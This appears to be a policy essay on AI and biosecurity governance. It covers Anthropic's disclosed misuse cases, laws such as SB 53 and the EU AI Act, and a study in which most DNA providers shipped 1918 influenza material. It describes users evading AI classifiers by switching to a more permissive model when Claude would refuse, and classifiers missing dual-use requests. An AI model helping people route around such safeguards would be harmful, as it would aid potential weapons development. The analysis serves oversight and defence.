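### The misuse Anthropic caught

A company's records can show what real users tried to do, which no test does. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had disclosed such evidence before. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes these people as working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries.

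The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted governments and other AI companies, but the operator returned within days.

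The platform's developer also built software that sent requests to another company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. This is direct evidence of switching between models, which limits how much one careful company can achieve. It does not show how common switching is, but at least one supplier thought enough customers wanted it to be worth automating.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic says its safeguards confined this work to its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which gave limited, mostly clerical help. If that's right, the classifiers on the stronger models worked. But the case shows that a company's best safeguards may not cover everything it sells, and someone reading the system card for its leading model could easily overlook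 this.

In the third case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on relatives of smallpox, and the classifiers did not block the request, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. The remaining cases concerned venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person and so could not cause a pandemic. The classifiers mostly let this work through by design, since they target known weapons that a novice might make.

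The disclosure is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has people who investigate biological misuse and that its classifiers blocked at least some of it. Inventing such detailed cases would have been risky because governments and other companies had received information about them. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it has an interest in how readers interpret them. It uses them to argue that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through trusted access, and in the same document it accuses several Chinese rivals of copying Claude.

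Outsiders cannot tell from the five cases how many others Anthropic missed, because a company that caught only five of 500 cases could publish the same report as one that caught all five. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. There may have been others that the search did not find.

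Anthropic could estimate its monitoring's detection rate more precisely by having outsiders create test accounts that behave like suspicious researchers. If the monitoring caught 40 of 50 test accounts, the true detection rate for accounts of that kind would probably be between about 66% and 90%. The result would apply only to real users who behave like the test accounts, and the most careful users would probably be harder to catch.

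Comparing two separate ways of finding misuse can help estimate how many accounts both have missed. Suppose classifier alerts turn up 20 worrying accounts and a separate search turns up 15, with 10 on both lists. Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, and their formula gives 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30 accounts in total. The two methods have found 25 different accounts, so about five remain undetected. If both methods overlook the same careful users, the real number is higher.

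### People who speak up

An employee who works on a classifier would probably know within days if someone switched it off. Whistleblowers can therefore reveal things that a company has kept out of its system cards and away from its auditors. But one employee may know only part of what is happening, and outsiders can learn little from an absence of complaints.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

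Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right about the dismissals. But if employees believe they could be fired for talking to an evaluator, they will tell evaluators less, even if the belief is mistaken. OpenAI makes this worse by controlling which employees its new assessors may talk to. Employees' fear matters less to an auditor who has the logs than to one who depends on interviews.

### Findings that would settle the matter

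Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, argues for deciding in advance what evidence should trigger a response. In 2023 he had to judge whether two bird flu infections in a Cambodian family were the start of a pandemic. His team had already agreed to look for sustained spread between people, and without signs of it he advised against alerting the president. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) proposes similar triggers for AI, including evidence that someone without advanced expertise had used a model to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert's judgement.

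The same approach can help to judge whether companies are keeping their promises. These findings would show real implementation across the industry:

- Independent testers using hidden, changing questions and ordinary accounts find low failure rates at every developer of a highly capable closed model, and the rates stay low for a year.
- Auditors with access to logs confirm that biological classifiers ran on all the products that were supposed to have them, and publish their conclusions with any redactions marked.
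- Several developers, including some that now disclose little, report the misuse they catch and how many planted accounts they miss.
- Outside researchers retrain newly released open-weight models and cannot easily restore dangerous biological knowledge.

These would show the reverse:

- A model's failure rate rises in the months after release, and the company does not announce a change.
- A model does well on published questions and badly on hidden ones of the same kind.
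- A company ends an evaluator's access or blocks publication after an unfavourable finding.
- Investigators find that a novice got past a safeguard the company had described as working and received help that solved a serious laboratory problem.
- Users blocked by one company routinely finish the same work on another company's model.

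## What laws and controls outside the companies add

Tests and audits can reveal that a company has switched off a safeguard, but they can't make the company switch it back on. A law could do that if it required the safeguard itself, but most of the rules in place by December 2026 require less.

### What the existing rules demand

| Demand | Rules | Must a company have a working biological safeguard? | Open-weight and foreign developers |
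|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy and follow it | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only if its own policy promises one | Covered if they are large enough and do business in the state |
| Assess and reduce the risk | EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | In effect yes, though the law doesn't say what kind | Covered if they offer a powerful enough model in the EU |
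| Submit to outside audits | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028; California's 2026 auditing laws | Audits can show whether a promised safeguard exists | Hard to enforce against a company with no business in the state |
| Cooperate voluntarily | US executive order of June 2026; White House accord signed later that year | No | The order's review apparently leaves out open weights; the accord's signers are American |

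SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a policy on catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. The law also forbids false statements about how a company manages these risks, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

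A company now takes a legal risk if it falsely claims to run a biological classifier. But it still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can change its policy if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law may discourage ambitious promises, because the state can fine a company for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one.

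SB 53 makes no exception for open weights, but its size limits leave out some lagging developers. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about $105 million, roughly a fifth of the law's revenue cutoff. Alibaba and Tencent are far above the cutoff, although California would find it harder to collect a fine from them than from a company in San Francisco. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach.

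The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose a "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, which is far more likely to affect its decisions than California's $1 million fine.

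The Act doesn't mention biological classifiers. Companies may sign an accompanying code of practice to show that they comply, and signers must always assess certain risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without some working safeguard, a developer whose model gives novices serious help with a pathogen would struggle to argue that it had reduced the risk.

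The Act's exemptions for open models do not cover models with systemic risk, so it can apply to Mistral and to any Chinese developer that offers a powerful enough model in Europe. But developers report mainly to regulators, and the public may still see very little. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines for only four months, so it is too early to know how strictly it will interpret the duty to reduce risk.

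Outside audits could fill part of the gap in the American state laws. Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Auditors who compare a company's conduct with its own policy can find out whether the classifier it describes is running on the products it is supposed to cover. However, a company with a weak policy could still pass such an audit.

The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. The June 2026 executive order asks companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for inspection, Semafor reported. It directs agencies to select these models by measuring their hacking ability, so it could miss a model that is dangerous in biology. CAISI's separate agreements with the leading companies cover biology, but they are also voluntary.

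President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House accord later that year. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that the accord leaves companies largely responsible for deciding what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. The companies' own policies already left both decisions to them.

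*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that the United States has no comprehensive federal system that requires secure model weights, review before release, outside audits or incident reports, or that lets officials stop a release.

### The DNA industry tried self-regulation first

Companies that make DNA to order faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical molecule, so a malicious customer might order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* recounts.

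The industry responded with gene synthesis screening, in which the company checks both the sequence and the customer. Several providers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and voluntarily agreed to screen orders at their own expense. The US government issued guidance the next year, but *Screening State of Play* notes that it was not binding. By one estimate, the consortium's members handle about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

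Screening DNA orders became a heavier burden as DNA got cheaper to make. If an order costs 100 to make and 5 to screen, screening adds 5% to the production cost, but it adds 20% if better technology cuts that cost to 25. Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* raises this problem and adds that companies screen inconsistently. For AI developers, the burden has fallen, because newer classifiers add about 1% to inference costs, down from about 5%.

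Free software has also helped DNA companies screen orders. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, credits low-cost tools with spreading screening and names three that are free and open-source. But the software only flags an order. Someone then has to contact the customer's institution and wait for an answer, and the customer may not want to wait.

In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested what the voluntary system would stop. With law enforcement's knowledge, they ordered genetic material from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and, in many cases, also from a toxin. The customer had no visible qualification for such work. US guidance advised a provider that recognised the material to confirm with the customer's institution that the research was legitimate.

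Of 38 providers, 36 shipped. Only one of the 36 asked the customer for evidence of authorisation, and it did so for the toxin but sent the influenza material without comment.

Poor screening software explains only part of this result. Several consortium members told the researchers that they had recognised the material but shipped it because it was legal and harmless by itself. No company could see what the others were supplying. Several also said that holding up such orders to ask questions would send customers to less careful firms. The researchers could not tell how many of the other companies had noticed anything.

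Edison and colleagues retested eight American companies outside the consortium several weeks after the authorities were due to speak to them. The new orders were easier to recognise, but all eight companies shipped them without asking for authorisation.

A buyer would still need laboratory skill to start a pandemic, and the researchers think the 1918 virus is unlikely to cause one today because related strains have given people some immunity. Esvelt also has an interest in wider screening, because he helped found SecureDNA, which offers one of the free screening systems. Even so, 36 out of 38 is a very poor result for an industry that had been screening voluntarily for well over a decade.

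The screening software worked at the DNA companies that recognised the order, but competition discouraged them from acting on its results. An AI company could likewise be reluctant to investigate if its monitoring flagged an important business customer. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform serving dozens of life scientists, so AI companies do not always give in to this pressure. The DNA companies were also dealing with individually harmless orders, whereas an AI classifier can block an answer that is dangerous by itself.

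The threat of criminal liability appears to have led some providers to increase screening after they had turned down free tools. Edison and colleagues report that screening increased markedly among providers serving French researchers after French rules on some of this material became more widely known in 2024. They give no figures for the increase, and even the French rules would not have covered their own orders. Still, this is better evidence than a forecast because it describes a change in what companies did.

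### The June 2026 letter and what followed

On 4 June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division called on Congress to make screening of DNA orders compulsory. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), which sets out the call, asks that DNA providers be required to check sequences, verify customers and keep records of orders. Makers of machines that synthesise DNA in a customer's own laboratory would also have to check requests and customers.

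Records matter because a provider may see nothing wrong with an order until somebody compares it with others. With records, investigators could trace a threat to its source even if each sequence had looked harmless. The signers also expect people to be less likely to misuse synthetic DNA if they know investigators can trace it.

The AI executives asked for rules on another industry, which would cost their own companies very little. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would welcome equally strict rules on AI models, though Amodei has separately called for some. The signatures from DNA companies are more informative, and include those of the head of Twist Bioscience, a large provider, and the chair of the consortium's board. As the prisoner's dilemma would predict, companies that already pay for screening have a clear reason to want their rivals to pay too.

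A law can also protect big companies from small competitors that can't afford to comply. AEI argues that uniform screening standards would instead support innovation and prevent established firms from shaping the rules in their own favor. This is fairly plausible for DNA, because free screening tools are available. It is less clear for AI, where a small developer can get a safety model for free but still has to pay for testing, investigators and the computing power to run the model.

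The letter urged Congress to act that session. Panjabi wrote in October that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

California acted first with AB 1864, signed on 30 September 2026. The law makes a federal screening framework from September 2024 binding on anyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in California, and on makers of synthesis machines. These companies must now do what the framework says they "should" do, and must publicly declare that they comply. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the text.

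The maximum penalty is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a violation that lasts a year. This could ruin a small provider, but a large one could absorb it. Provisions that the framework schedules for October 2026 or later will not be binding in California until October 2027.

The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by one of the letter's signers, credits California but warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws. It also argues that rules without audits or consequences are voluntary in practice. AB 1864 has consequences, but it relies on companies' own declarations and provides for no audits. Edison and colleagues' results suggest that someone should place test orders to check those declarations.

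### The case against compulsion

Lawmakers who act early can easily target the wrong danger. Amodei argues that this was a serious risk in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew quite how AI's dangers would appear or how to test for them. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it has become hard to control. Biological testing supports his argument, because leading models had passed expert level on most public question sets by mid-2025, and regulators would already learn very little from a law built around those tests.

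Gene synthesis rules can also become outdated. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences won't be enough once new organisms become relatively easy to design. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) adds that screening based on resemblance to known threats may miss AI-designed variants. California tied its law to the 2024 federal framework and excluded later revisions unless the legislature adopts them. This prevents a weaker federal version from lowering the state's standard, but it also delays any improvements until the legislature acts.

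A law can avoid much of this problem by specifying the result and leaving the method open. The Belfer Center suggests that the government define the safety outcomes, that federal bodies such as CAISI set technical standards, and that licensed private auditors enforce them. For example, a regulator could require a model's failure rate to stay below a set level on hidden questions that testers rewrite every year. Developers could then replace their classifiers whenever they found better ones. The regulator would still need experts to choose the questions and the limit, and private auditors might be lenient with companies that can replace them.

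Companies can also meet legal requirements without becoming safer. A company's lawyers can write a policy that satisfies SB 53 without the company improving its filters. Outside tests are the obvious remedy, and Edison and colleagues want regular stress tests of DNA providers for this reason.

The burden on legitimate biology is harder to deal with. If regulators punish a company when its model helps an attacker, but not when it refuses a vaccine researcher, the company will set its filters to refuse more. When safeguards are voluntary, that researcher can still use a competitor's model. A legal requirement on every developer would help the careful company by removing the competitor's advantage, but it would also leave the researcher with no other model to turn to.

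Regulators could reduce this harm by measuring false refusals as well as dangerous answers and by requiring workable trusted access. Edison and colleagues propose something similar for DNA, with a simple electronic registration before purchase and automatic checks by the provider. Such schemes would need to be quick, because registration is of little use to a hospital scientist who has to wait three weeks for permission to ask one question.

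National law also doesn't reach many developers abroad. California can't do much to a company with no business there, and even the EU can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. China's draft export ban covers hacking tools but not biology. Strict rules in one country could therefore push some users towards less protected foreign models. That risk is a good argument for international agreement and for controls on physical materials, but a weaker one against domestic rules, because most of the best closed models still come from American companies that are subject to American law.

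Officials who can block a model for safety reasons might use that power against a company they dislike. Amodei accepts this risk and wants the power limited to four subjects, including biological weapons, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### From transparency to binding tests

To address the problem of early legislation, Amodei proposed starting with transparency. Companies would disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and lawmakers would use what they learned to write narrower rules once the risks became clearer. California and New York have roughly followed this approach, and it has already been useful because critics can find faults in a safety policy only if they can read it.

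He now thinks that stage is over. He compares powerful AI models to aircraft, which regulators inspect before they may carry passengers. A qualified third party, either a government agency or an authorised private organisation, would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If the results were bad enough, the government could stop or reverse the release.

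His evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology. He relies mainly on Claude Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity and says that biological risks "may soon follow". The screening letter he signed the same month described the evidence on present-day biosecurity threats as "genuinely mixed", which is consistent with the inconclusive laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

Compulsory testing seems justified even though the evidence is mixed, because it costs little compared with a pandemic and would make the evidence clearer. A power to block releases is harder to justify without some agreement on which test results would be bad enough to use it.

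### Triggers agreed in advance

Panjabi's proposal addresses that gap by assigning an action to each warning sign in advance. His first trigger is a novice solving expert-level laboratory problems with AI. For that trigger, he wants independent testing before release, and he does not think companies' voluntary disclosures are enough.

His second trigger is an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, placed with a DNA company or run through an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to mark and trace what biological design tools produce. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. His response to that is wider screening by DNA companies, makers of synthesis machines and laboratories that carry out experiments remotely.

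Triggers of this kind address fairly well both the fear of writing rules too early and the fear of delay, because the strictest measures wait for evidence and officials have already agreed what to do when it appears. A trigger would need legal force to meet both concerns, because a company that had only promised to act on one could rewrite the promise once the trigger was met.

However, screening and independent testing have to be in place before a trigger appears, because officials would rely on them to detect it. Nobody will notice a dangerous AI-generated sequence at a DNA company that doesn't screen, and without independent tests, there is no reliable way to discover that novices are solving expert problems.

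Officials would also have to choose evidence that can arrive in time for them to act. A statistically significant doubling of novices' odds of success in the laboratory trial would have been a poor trigger, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial would probably have missed a real doubling. Officials might sensibly act on a combination of weaker signals, such as steady progress on the intermediate steps and reports of real misuse, and accept some false alarms.

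### Where company safeguards fit

RAND places model safeguards in the first of four layers of defence. Its strategy contains nine measures in all, according to Axios.

| Layer | Examples | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to dangerous information | Model safeguards, trusted access, tiers of access to sensitive biological data | AI developers, universities, biotechnology companies |
| Limit access to materials | Gene synthesis screening | DNA companies, makers of synthesis machines |
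| Detect misuse early | Real-time monitoring | AI developers, governments, health agencies |
| Respond and identify the attacker | Vaccines and treatments, investigation of an outbreak's source | Governments, health agencies, drug companies |

AI companies control only part of the access to dangerous biological information. Much of it is in open scientific databases and specialised biological tools, many of which come from universities. RAND's Steph Guerra told Axios that she wants large new biological datasets to help cure diseases, with the most sensitive data open only to legitimate scientists. Restricting access would still have a downside, because biology has benefited a great deal from publishing its data freely.

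The second layer works whichever model an attacker used, so it can partly make up for a model without safeguards. In the earlier example, about 36% of the uplift remained, and perfecting the careful companies' safeguards barely changed that. If screening then stopped half of the remaining attackers who relied on AI, the added risk would fall to about 18% of its level without either layer, assuming that risk rises in proportion to uplift. Even mediocre screening could therefore reduce the risk far more than perfecting those companies' safeguards. This helps explain why the forecasters expected such a large benefit from measures that included mandatory screening.

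Edison and colleagues warn that language models can help people evade DNA screening, so an unprotected model weakens the second layer as well as the first. AI developers can help DNA companies by setting their own classifiers to block requests for help with this.

Guerra puts more hope in the last two layers against a state with a biological weapons programme, which model safeguards alone would not slow. RAND also treats public health preparation, which AI companies cannot provide, as a deterrent, since a government has less to gain from releasing a pathogen if its target can quickly contain the outbreak and trace it.
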